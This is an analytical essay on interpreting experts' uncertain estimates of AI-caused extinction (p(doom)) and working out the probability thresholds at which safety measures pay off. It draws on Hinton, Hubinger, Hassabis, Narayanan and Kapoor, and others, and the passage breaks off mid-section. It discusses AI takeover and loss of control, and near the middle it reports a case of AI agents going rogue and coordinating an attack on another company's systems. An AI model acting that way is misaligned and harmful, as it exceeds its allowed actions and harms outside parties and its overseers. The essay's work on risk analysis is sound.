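# Turning expert statements of agnosticism into usable probabilities for AI risk decisions

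## What experts say when they say they do not know

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) believe that future systems could do humanity irreparable harm. When interviewers ask them how likely that is, they often answer that nobody knows. Some also give a percentage, while others refuse to. Governments, companies and funders still have to decide whether to pay for safety measures, and what a measure is worth depends partly on how likely the harm is.

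*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. *Agnosticism* means declining to believe either a claim or its denial. An agnostic may still give a probability. For example, someone who puts the chance of rain at 40% believes neither that it will rain nor that it will stay dry. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, probably the best-known agnostic about AI catastrophe, has given several figures for his P(doom).

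### Hinton's numbers

Hinton's research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems and won him a Nobel Prize. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In April 2025 he told CBS that the probability of AI systems becoming much smarter than people and taking control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and that nearly all experts could agree on that range. He then put it at "sort of 10% to 20%" and called this a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

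Hinton is confident in the wide interval and expects his colleagues to share it, but he has hardly any confidence in the narrow one. Even the wide interval excludes the view that the danger is a fantasy. At the high end, it excludes the 99.99% estimate from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, which appears in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, so the experts do not quite all agree on it.

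Three months later the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton whether he put the risk of something catastrophic at about 20% in the next 20 years. "More or less, yes," Hinton answered, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), adding that such numbers "are all just gut feelings" and that there was no really good way to estimate them. The two men also clarified that they meant a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, not the certain death of a fifth of humanity.

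On 9 September 2026 the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he believed that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, adding, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes this answer but summarizes it as endorsing "over 10%", which is more than he said. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he endorsed 10%, not more. A Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), adds that Hinton thought it would be silly to say 1%, and that he had shortened his time frame from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or fewer. Days later, on Australian radio, he went back to the wide interval. Wood's *Godfather of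 AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (2026) reports him saying that the honest range is well above 1% and well below 99%, and that nobody knows what figure to give.

*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton told the *Guardian* in October that he was not predicting anything specific and was pointing to a serious risk. He compared it to a bus, saying that anyone who heard the bus had a 10% possibility of crashing would stay off it.

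Hinton retreats only slightly from his number here, giving up the precision of the 10% but keeping its order of magnitude. The bus comparison works only if the figure is roughly the right size. People board buses every day knowing there is some chance of a crash, and they would board this one if the chance were one in a million. Keeping the order of magnitude also fits with his dismissing 1% a month earlier.

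### Other answers to the same question

Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who leads Google DeepMind, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (July 2025) that he has no p(doom) number because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there", and he calls the practice a little ridiculous. He then says that the risk is "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and that defining and addressing it probably needs ten times the present effort. His colleague Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, says only that "it's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing, in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026).

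Yann LeCun, who like Hinton is called a "godfather of AI", thinks the danger is much smaller than Hinton does. Axios reports that LeCun considers any guess a wild one, and quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton describes the quality of the guess in almost the same words, so a listener who hears only that an expert's estimate is a wild guess cannot tell whether the expert thinks the danger is large or small.

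The most widely read estimate of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. On 8 September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), gives no probability. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." 凤凰网科技 wrongly attributes this figure to Coxon, and Briefly News' *Shut It Down* describes Hubinger as a former employee, although only Coxon had resigned.

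Hubinger also narrowed the claim in a way that many retellings omit. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects such estimates altogether. He told Axios (2026) in July that the idea of AI being the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". Constantin recounts that in September Huang said Hinton's 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton and Hubinger also think humanity is more likely than not to survive, so Huang presumably means that the probability of AI ending humanity is too small to bother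 with. That is also an estimate, and it has no better scientific basis than Hinton's.

### Which doom, and by when

These figures are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome and deadline, and mostly they do not. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists this alongside estimates of extinction as though they measured the same thing.

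| Speaker | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, April 2025 | AI takes control | None | 10% to 20%, a "wild guess" |
| Hinton, July 2025 | AI kills everyone | 20 years | About 20%, a gut feeling |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
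| Hassabis, July 2025 | Civilisation destroys itself (the interviewer's wording) | None | No number; non-zero, probably non-negligible |
| LeCun | "Doom", undefined | None | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust |

Hinton's estimates show that a percentage without a deadline can stand for very different degrees of alarm. His 20% over twenty years, from July 2025, and his 10% over ten years, from September 2026, are nearly the same estimate if the risk is constant from year to year. A 20% risk over twenty years leaves an 80% chance of surviving two decades, so the chance of surviving each one is the square root of 0.8, or about 89%, and the risk per decade is about 11%. Royle gives Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction within three decades, which on the same assumption is only 3.5% to 7% per decade. CBS News, in *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from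 humans*, gives the same 10% to 20% as the chance of AI "eventually" taking control, with no date. The assumption of constant risk is crude, and Hinton would reject it because he thinks the danger arrives with systems smarter than people, but it is good enough for this comparison.

Hinton has given much the same figure for AI takeover and for human extinction by AI. If AI could kill everyone only by first taking control, extinction can be no more probable than takeover. Either he thinks a takeover would almost certainly end in extinction, or, more plausibly, he was answering two interviewers loosely and did not mean the figures to be compared this closely.

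Some statements are also conditional. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. That is close to certainty about what follows if the condition holds. To get an overall probability of losing control, one would also need the probability that the condition holds and the probability of losing control if it does not.

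### Degrees of belief and the lack of knowledge

Hinton's 10% is usually called a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim is as confident that it is true as they would be of drawing a red ball at random from an urn of ten red balls and ninety white ones.

The comparison measures how strong a belief is, but not what supports it. With the urn, the 10% comes from known contents and a random draw, so further study cannot improve it. If a coin has already been tossed and covered, it shows either heads or tails, but a person who has not looked should still have a credence of one half. This uncertainty comes entirely from the observer's lack of information, and looking at the coin would remove it. Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic.

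Uncertainty about AI catastrophe is largely of the second kind. Whether the methods for controlling very capable systems will work depends mostly on facts about those systems that nobody yet knows. Hassabis treats it this way on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he says some problems may turn out far easier than people thought and others harder, and proposes research to define the risks more precisely. Axios observes that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas outsiders interpret it like a one-in-ten chance of an aeroplane failing. The bus comparison encourages the outsiders' interpretation, because a bus company can estimate its risk from its accident record. There is no comparable record of civilisations that have built superintelligence.

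The distinction also helps explain why Hinton said in April 2025 that the probability was "very likely" between 1% and 99%. He would hardly need to guess at his own credence. The remark makes more sense if he meant the figure that someone who properly understood these systems would reach, which he cannot now work out. On that reading, his "10% to 20%" is what he feels in the meantime.

On this point Huang is partly right. The 10% is not based on any frequency or tested model, and Hinton has said so himself more often than his critics have. He told CNN, in a remark Axios reprints, that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". But the objection applies equally to every other figure, including one close to zero.

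### Track records

A forecaster's track record can also give an unsupported number some authority. She is well *calibrated* if about a tenth of the claims to which she gives 10% come true, and about half of those to which she gives 50%. Assessing calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, but human extinction from AI can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. A safe decade would not refute Hubinger or Hinton either, because someone who gives catastrophe a little over 10% thinks survival is much more likely.

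Hinton's record on other questions includes a famous miss. In 2016 he said that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. He has since called this "a bad prediction", in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), partly because cheaper scans create demand for more of them. He told Thompson that he had been wrong by about a factor of three, and Digital Watch reports that he attributed some of the error to underestimating how conservative medicine is. The miss is a reason to distrust his dates, and so perhaps the recent shortening of his time frame, but it bears less on his 10%. He attached no probability to the radiology forecast, so it cannot show whether the things he calls 10% likely happen a tenth of the time. Huang's "all" is also too strong. Hinton replied, in Constantin, that only a few years earlier AI agents going rogue and communicating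 among themselves had sounded like science fiction to people, and that it had since come true; that summer a large group of OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack on another company's systems.

### Why the size of the number matters

Decision-makers want a probability so that they can calculate the *expected loss* from a possible event, which is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, measured in whatever unit a government uses to compare harms with budgets. At a probability of 10% the expected loss is 100 units, and at 20% it is 200. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth up to 10 units in the first case and 20 in the second.

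Hinton's bus argument has this form, but it leaves out what people would lose by forgoing AI. Someone who stays off a bus loses a few minutes, whereas forgoing AI would mean giving up the cures, energy and abundance that Hassabis hopes for. Hassabis says he would worry for humanity if nothing like AI were on the way. So although both men say that the risk is real and that nobody can quantify it, they give different advice. Hassabis recommends "cautious optimism", while Hinton, in Wood, says it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people until somebody has worked out how to keep them under control. Better probabilities would not by themselves settle that disagreement.

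They would settle part of it, however, and the experts' professions of ignorance lead to different inputs to the multiplication. Hinton's answer on *Newsnight* was 10%, which gives an expected loss of 100 units. His answer to CBS was between 1% and 99%, which gives anything from 10 to 990 units. Hassabis's answer, "probably non-negligible", clearly provides some information but no number to multiply by. "I don't know" could therefore be read as a probability, a range, or no estimate at all.

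## Finding the probability at which the decision changes

A government must either fund a safety measure or not, and a wide range of probabilities can lead to the same decision. It therefore makes sense to start with the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the measure is worth its cost. The threshold determines how precise the expert's answer has to be. If the threshold is below 1%, for example, "between 1% and 99%" is precise enough to justify funding the measure.

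### The formula and two measures

If p is the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, a measure that prevents a share s of the expected loss saves s × p × L. It is worth buying if that comes to more than its cost, c. Dividing both sides by s × L gives the condition p > c / (s × L), or in words:

threshold = cost / (share of loss prevented × loss)

In the earlier example, the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units. Two hypothetical measures would each reduce the expected loss by a tenth. Measure A, perhaps a research programme, costs 1 unit. Measure B, perhaps a long delay in building more capable systems, costs 20 units. If the catastrophe were certain, either measure would save 100 units, so A's threshold is 1/100, or 1%, and B's is 20/100, or 20%. These thresholds assume that each measure is adopted alone. If a government had already adopted A, only 900 units of loss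 would be left to reduce, so B would save 90 units and its threshold would rise to about 22%.

Here is what the experts' answers imply for the two measures, on the generous assumption that all of them had the same 1,000-unit catastrophe in mind:

| Answer | Measure A (threshold 1%) | Measure B (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: more than 1%, less than 99% | Buy | Open |
| Hinton: 10% to 20% | Buy | Breaks even at best |
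| Hubinger: more than 10% | Buy | Open |
| Amodei: 25% | Buy | Buy |
| Hassabis: "probably non-negligible" | Open | Open |

Hinton's range is wide, but it is enough to justify A, whose net benefit across the range runs from 0 to 98 units. His words "very likely" leave a small chance that the probability is below 1%, but then the government would lose at most the 1 unit that A costs. B's net benefit runs from a loss of 19 units to a gain of 79, so deciding on B requires further rules.

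Economists already use this method on other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates how dangerous biological catastrophes would have to be for faster science to do more harm than good. The break-even danger is 0.16% a year, equivalent to a catastrophe that kills half of humanity every 320 years. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists' estimates imply a danger of 0.0385%, while those of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, imply 0.0021%. The two figures differ by a factor of 18, but both are well below break-even, so the answer is the same whichever group is right.

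### From agnosticism to precaution

Not knowing the probability can therefore be a reason to adopt a measure, if the measure is cheap enough. The philosopher Huw Price makes the general argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The threshold formula gives the same result because the loss is in the denominator, so a larger loss lowers the threshold. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend. He thinks that with so much at stake, we should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about, and that the "no worry" arguments he hears do not come close to providing it.

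Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The catastrophe would cause a loss that is enormous compared with the cost of the measure.
2. Someone who does not know how likely the catastrophe is has no good reason to put its probability below the threshold.
3. The measure would prevent a real share of the loss and would not do comparable harm.
4. A measure is worth buying if it saves more in expectation than it costs.

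Most of the difficulty is in the second premise. Only "my probability is above 1%" meets the condition, and "I can't rule out a probability above 1%" is a weaker claim. An agnostic can get from the weaker claim to a probability of her own by averaging. Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that there is no risk, and 10% likely that the worried experts are right to put the risk at 10%. Her overall probability is a tenth of 10%, or 1%, which is A's threshold. To fall below it, she would have to be more than 90% sure that the worried experts are wrong, which is a lot of confidence for someone who says she has no idea. To reach B's threshold, however, she would have to be certain that the risk was 20%, or give real weight to people who put it far higher. The second premise is therefore plausible for low thresholds but weak for high ones.

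Price's examples do not always stay within this limit. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks AI should meet a much stricter standard than the managers' and suggests that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. On the figures used here, a measure with a threshold of one in ten million would have to cost a hundred-thousandth of a unit, whereas Measure A costs one unit. A probability that low might justify listening to a warning, which is mostly what Price wants from the journal editors he is criticising, but it does not justify much spending. Bengio, by contrast, would accept finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" in return for safer AI, which is closer to Measure B.

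The mathematician Timothy Gowers has acted on the argument in a form that required little of him. When a colleague founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, Gowers joined its advisory panel because he did not know how worried to be and, given the stakes, wanted as many people as possible to think about the risk (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

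An even thinner version of the argument uses no probabilities. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* reasons that AI will probably bring enormous and rapid change, that such change is hard to steer, and that the result could therefore be very bad for people. The paper calls talk of a precise p(doom) distracting at best and recommends general readiness, such as competent governments and a better understanding of the technology. But "could" is compatible with a probability of one in a billion, so this version supports only measures that would be worth having anyway.

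### Cowen and Alexander

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen used the same ignorance to argue that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would lead to, and that nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects either. In his words, "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." He also distrusts long chains of argument about doom. He thinks people who keep arguing tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together.

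The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have literally no idea how it could go" that "it'll be fine". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

He then tries three ways of turning Cowen's post into a valid argument. First, Cowen may mean that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so the starting probability should be very low. But one could just as well count the times a more intelligent species has succeeded its ancestor, and Alexander says the ancestor died out every time. Cowen gives no argument for choosing one comparison over the other. Second, he may mean that extinction is one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, anyone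 could lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking of more things the aliens might want. Third, he may mean that an unproved danger has zero probability. Alexander compares this to the reasoning of doctors who, early in the coronavirus pandemic, took the absence of studies on human-to-human spread as evidence that there was none.

Alexander is right about the probability, because "pretty unlikely" is an estimate and does not follow from agnosticism. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* adds that engineers can say a reactor design might melt down without being able to predict the long-run effects of nuclear power. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* objects that Cowen also called recent AI progress unpredictable, although some of the people building the systems predicted it correctly. This objection is weaker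 than it seems, because Cowen allows that people can forecast the short term, if imperfectly.

Yet Cowen and Alexander disagree about less than their tone suggests. Cowen supports alignment research in the same post and has funded some of it through his grant programme, so he would presumably support Measure A. Alexander put the risk at 33% in his reply, and *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) gives his stated range as one in five to one in three, the low end of which meets Measure B's threshold. They disagree about measures like B, where some of Cowen's arguments do not depend on the probability. He says that the old stability is ending whatever anyone does, that international cooperation is unavailable, that waiting might mean a "more Chinese" version of the problem, and that AI could help with other existential risks. If he is right, slowing AI down does more harm than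 it seems to and prevents less, both of which raise the threshold. None of Alexander's three reconstructions addresses these arguments.

### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these probabilities. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider the three ways a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic. An inductive estimate relies on past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model of how the event comes about. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has such a model of technical progress and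 governance. That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Forecasters' track records cannot show that the subjective estimates are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why with a thought experiment that compares a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that she never gives a figure below 1%. She exaggerates every remote danger, perhaps ten-thousandfold. Yet being 95% sure of telling the two apart by their scores would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. This is a particular problem for Measure A, because its 1% threshold requires us to distinguish people who are right to say 2% from people who say 2% about everything remote.

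The tournament figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite are less damaging than they look when compared with a threshold. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the high end of the first group and the low end of the second differ by a factor of at least 100. But at least three quarters of each group are below 20%, so the tournament's answer on B is fairly clearly no. The groups split on A. Hinton's range, by contrast, settled A but left B open. The argument from agnosticism therefore does not apply to a typical superforecaster, who is not agnostic about whether the probability exceeds 1%.

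Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political objection. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants restrictions has to justify the estimate behind them. Price puts the burden of proof on the other side, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does much more harm than wrongly preparing for one. Both are partly right, since the threshold rises with the cost of the restriction and falls with the size of the possible loss. But Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned with what a government owes the people it coerces, which the formula omits unless it is counted as a cost.

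The usual reply to complaints about bad numbers is that decision-makers who refuse to use them still have to choose. A government that accepts the other figures and still declines Measure A is acting as if the probability were below 1%, which is as unsupported as Hinton's 10%. Price similarly argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested judgments, and notes that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. Bengio thinks polls of experts are informative because experts' intuitions draw on what they know, but he would not base policy on polls alone.

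Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The other benefits of such a policy cover its cost, so the formula gives it a threshold of zero. If Measure A also saved 1 unit through better protection against ordinary hacking, no one would need Hinton's estimate to decide on it. This advice is sound but limited, because it rules out every measure whose only benefit is preventing the catastrophe, however little it costs. One reader commenting on the essay asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

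Hubinger's "more than 10%" drew new complaints in September 2026. Jake Gold, a software engineer, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, when there is no data and no established field with a record of predicting such events. He does not object to public warnings, only to the made-up figures in them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". This is reasonable advice for talking to the public. But an official cannot use a warning to choose between A and B if it gives no indication of how large the probability is, and she will end up supplying the number herself, based on how frightened the expert looked. Asking whether the probability is above or below 1% at least demands less false precision than asking for an exact figure.

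In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) says that many predictions are small talk, bids for attention or ways of building a reputation, and he doubts that trading P(doom) figures is a good way into a serious conversation about regulation. He does report one set of forecasts with definite outcomes and dates. A new project that uses AI systems as forecasters puts the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Even an upper limit can be useful. If AI is less than 5% likely to kill a billion people by 2050, it is less than 5% likely to kill everyone by then, and a government planning to that date would turn down B.

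### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

One problem with the formula is that the threshold shrinks towards zero as the loss grows. If someone counts all the people who might ever live and puts the loss at a billion units instead of 1,000, Measure B's threshold drops from 20% to one in five million, and hardly anyone could be confident that the probability was lower than that. With a large enough loss, any measure against any imaginable danger passes. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

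Price and Bengio both reply that the probabilities under discussion are not tiny. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to extinction-level harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that figure, and they criticise such surveys because the respondents are mostly self-selected. But the reply would still hold with a much lower figure. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260, thousands of times more than one in five million. The reply also depends on the loss being finite, which Bengio accepts, saying there is no need to take the losses to infinity. Price's position is weaker because his own threshold of one in ten million is easily low enough for the mugging to work. He concedes that a practical answer has to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm.

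Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that with billions of lives at stake, even an ordinary probability like 1% seems to justify drastic steps such as halting AI development. The calculation does support such steps if the loss from AI is the only large number in it. But halting development could also reduce humanity's protection against pandemics or other threats to the species, and someone who counts future generations when valuing the loss from AI has to count them when valuing that lost protection.

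### What the measure would change

All of this assumes that a measure prevents a tenth of the loss. An expert who has no idea how likely the catastrophe is may know just as little about what would prevent it. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They had not thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so they could not have worked out what to build even from a perfect forecast. Similarly, a government with a correct p(doom) of 10% could not decide from that alone whether to pay for research, inspections or a treaty.

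Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The figure is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point, say from 10% to 9.9%. If he means a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the answer is about 800,000 lives. On the first reading, the calculation doesn't depend on whether the risk started at 10% or 50%. But it does depend on whether a new institute will achieve a tenth of a point, which is no easier to estimate than the size of the risk.

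Changing the share prevented, with everything else as before, moves the thresholds a long way:

| Share of loss prevented | Threshold for A | Threshold for B |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.1% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | Never worth buying |

The top row helps in interpreting *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In its economic model, society would give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at estimates as low as LeCun's, which the model sets at 1%. The model compares a world with risky AI to one in which these payments guarantee a good outcome, and no actual safety programme offers that guarantee. The result is therefore an estimate of what removing the risk entirely would be worth, and is little help in deciding whether to fund a particular laboratory.

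When the share of the expected loss that a measure would prevent is uncertain, the threshold depends on the average share. A measure with an even chance of preventing 20% or nothing has the same threshold as one that reliably prevents 10%. The threshold can rise sharply if the measure might do harm. If a measure is equally likely to prevent 10% of the expected loss or add 5% to it, the average is 2.5%, and the thresholds rise to 4% for A and 80% for B. If the possible harm were 10% instead of 5%, the average would be zero and no probability of catastrophe would justify buying the measure.

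Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. Their longer essay, Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, warns that drastic interventions could make things much worse and instead recommends resilience, meaning a society better able to absorb harm. A later piece, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, supports this by arguing that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences out. They may be right, but "likely to increase" is itself a probability judgment about an unprecedented situation, with no better reference class than p(doom).

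An expert's probability may also already account for some safety efforts. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI with asteroids. If we saw a large asteroid coming, we would try to deflect it, so to decide whether to build deflectors we need the probability of impact if nobody tries. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of selling them. The reader concludes that the probabilities are useless. That goes too far, but an official does need to know which safety efforts Hinton was assuming when he said 10%. If he was already counting on something like Measure A, the 10% is the risk that remains with that measure in place.

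Finally, a measure may work best where the risk is lowest, in which case its average share overstates the loss it prevents. Suppose an expert's 10% comes from two equally likely possibilities: either controlling advanced AI is hard and the risk is 18%, or it is fairly easy and the risk is 2%. A research programme prevents a fifth of the loss in the easy case and none of it in the hard one. The expected loss in the easy case is 20 units, a fifth of that is 4, and the easy case is only half likely, so the programme saves 2 of the 100 units of expected loss. Its effective share is therefore 2%, although its average share across the two cases is 10%, as in the original example, which would imply a saving of 10 units. At a 2% share, A's threshold is 5%, which the expert's 10% still exceeds, but Hinton's "more than 1%" no longer does.

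## Working out what the expert's words mean

An official who knows her thresholds can ask whether an expert's "I don't know" falls above or below them. Often she can't tell from the words alone, because people say them for different reasons. A researcher who has never looked into AI catastrophe may say that nobody knows how likely it is, and so may one who has studied it for ten years and distrusts every estimate she has made.

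### Six kinds of "I don't know"

Philosophers have found a similar variety in agnosticism about God and other matters. Ferrari and Incurvati distinguish several agnostic stances, and Avnur (2020), in *What is Wrong with Agnostic Belief?*, notes that evidence can fail to settle a claim in various ways. An official deciding about AI needs to tell six cases apart:

| What the expert means | How to recognise it | What it supports |
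|---|---|---|
| She has not studied the question | She cannot describe the main arguments, or sends the official to someone else | Nothing |
| The evidence balances | She can describe strong evidence on both sides | About 50%, if she has counted everything she knows |
| The evidence is too thin to favour any number | Every figure seems arbitrary to her, and one new result could change her mind | Only the exclusion of figures she is willing to rule out |
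| The question is unclear | She asks which outcome, and by when | Nothing until someone restates the question |
| She knows a range but has no best guess | She is firm about the limits and refuses to choose within them | The limits |
| She has a number and will not give it | She objects to how people would use it, but gives advice that makes sense only for some probabilities | A rough bound, inferred from the advice |

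Not having studied a question is different from having studied it and found no answer. The philosopher Jane Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, asks whether her mother served on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One reader thinks about it, realises that he has no relevant evidence and suspends judgement. Another starts thinking, but is interrupted by the plumber and forgets the question. Neither has a belief about the jury, but only the first reader can report anything about the evidence. Anyone who knew that the mother lived in Quebec, where women could not serve on juries in 1970, could answer no. An engineer who has spent her career making chips faster, and who says that nobody knows the risk from AI, may not have thought the question through either.

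An expert who says "the evidence balances" often doesn't mean 50%. If she thought last year that catastrophe was 2% likely, and this year's research has been equally encouraging and discouraging, she should still think it 2% likely. Her figure also doesn't show how she arrived at it. She might say 2% because she has good evidence that AI is safe, or because she has no evidence and is treating catastrophe as one of fifty equally likely futures. Bayesianism is the theory that rational credences obey the rules of probability and change with the evidence according to those rules. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) discusses the philosopher John Norton's complaint that this theory cannot distinguish neutral evidence from evidence against a claim.

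To illustrate thin evidence, Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. Many people feel that it would be a mistake to give an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, even for someone with unlimited computing power. Elga rejects this view, but it is close to what Hassabis told the Lex Fridman Podcast when he said it is "hugely uncertain" what AI systems will be able to do, how fast they will take off and how controllable they will be.

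Having thin evidence is also different from knowing the odds but not the result. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, imagines two people with tickets. Sophie knows that hers is for a lottery, how many tickets there are and that exactly one will win. Philo doesn't know whether his is a lottery ticket. Both could say that they have no evidence that their own ticket will win, but only Sophie knows enough to work out a probability. Someone forecasting the effects of superintelligence is much more like Philo.

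Even a good answer can be hard to use if the question was unclear. If Hassabis had answered "7%" when asked about civilisation destroying itself, the figure would have covered nuclear war as well as AI.

Experts who have a number often keep it to themselves for the reason Hassabis gave, that it would suggest too much precision. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in Issues in Science and Technology, lists this among the reasons experts are reluctant to express their uncertainty. It also gives an example of what can happen when listeners have to guess. In autumn 2005, before a meeting about avian flu, Fischhoff and his colleagues asked the participants how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts put it at around 10%, though a few went higher. The technology experts gave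 much higher figures. Fischhoff's explanation is that they had probably seen how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high.

### Whether agnosticism is a credence

If "I'm agnostic" always meant a credence near 50%, the official could skip most of this work. Philosophers who define agnosticism by credence usually start with a similar idea. Brössel and Eder's *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)* describes a "naive account" on which people believe claims in which their credence is high, disbelieve those in which it is low, and suspend judgement on those in the middle. On this view, an agnostic about AI catastrophe would put its probability well above 20%, and Measure B would be worth buying.

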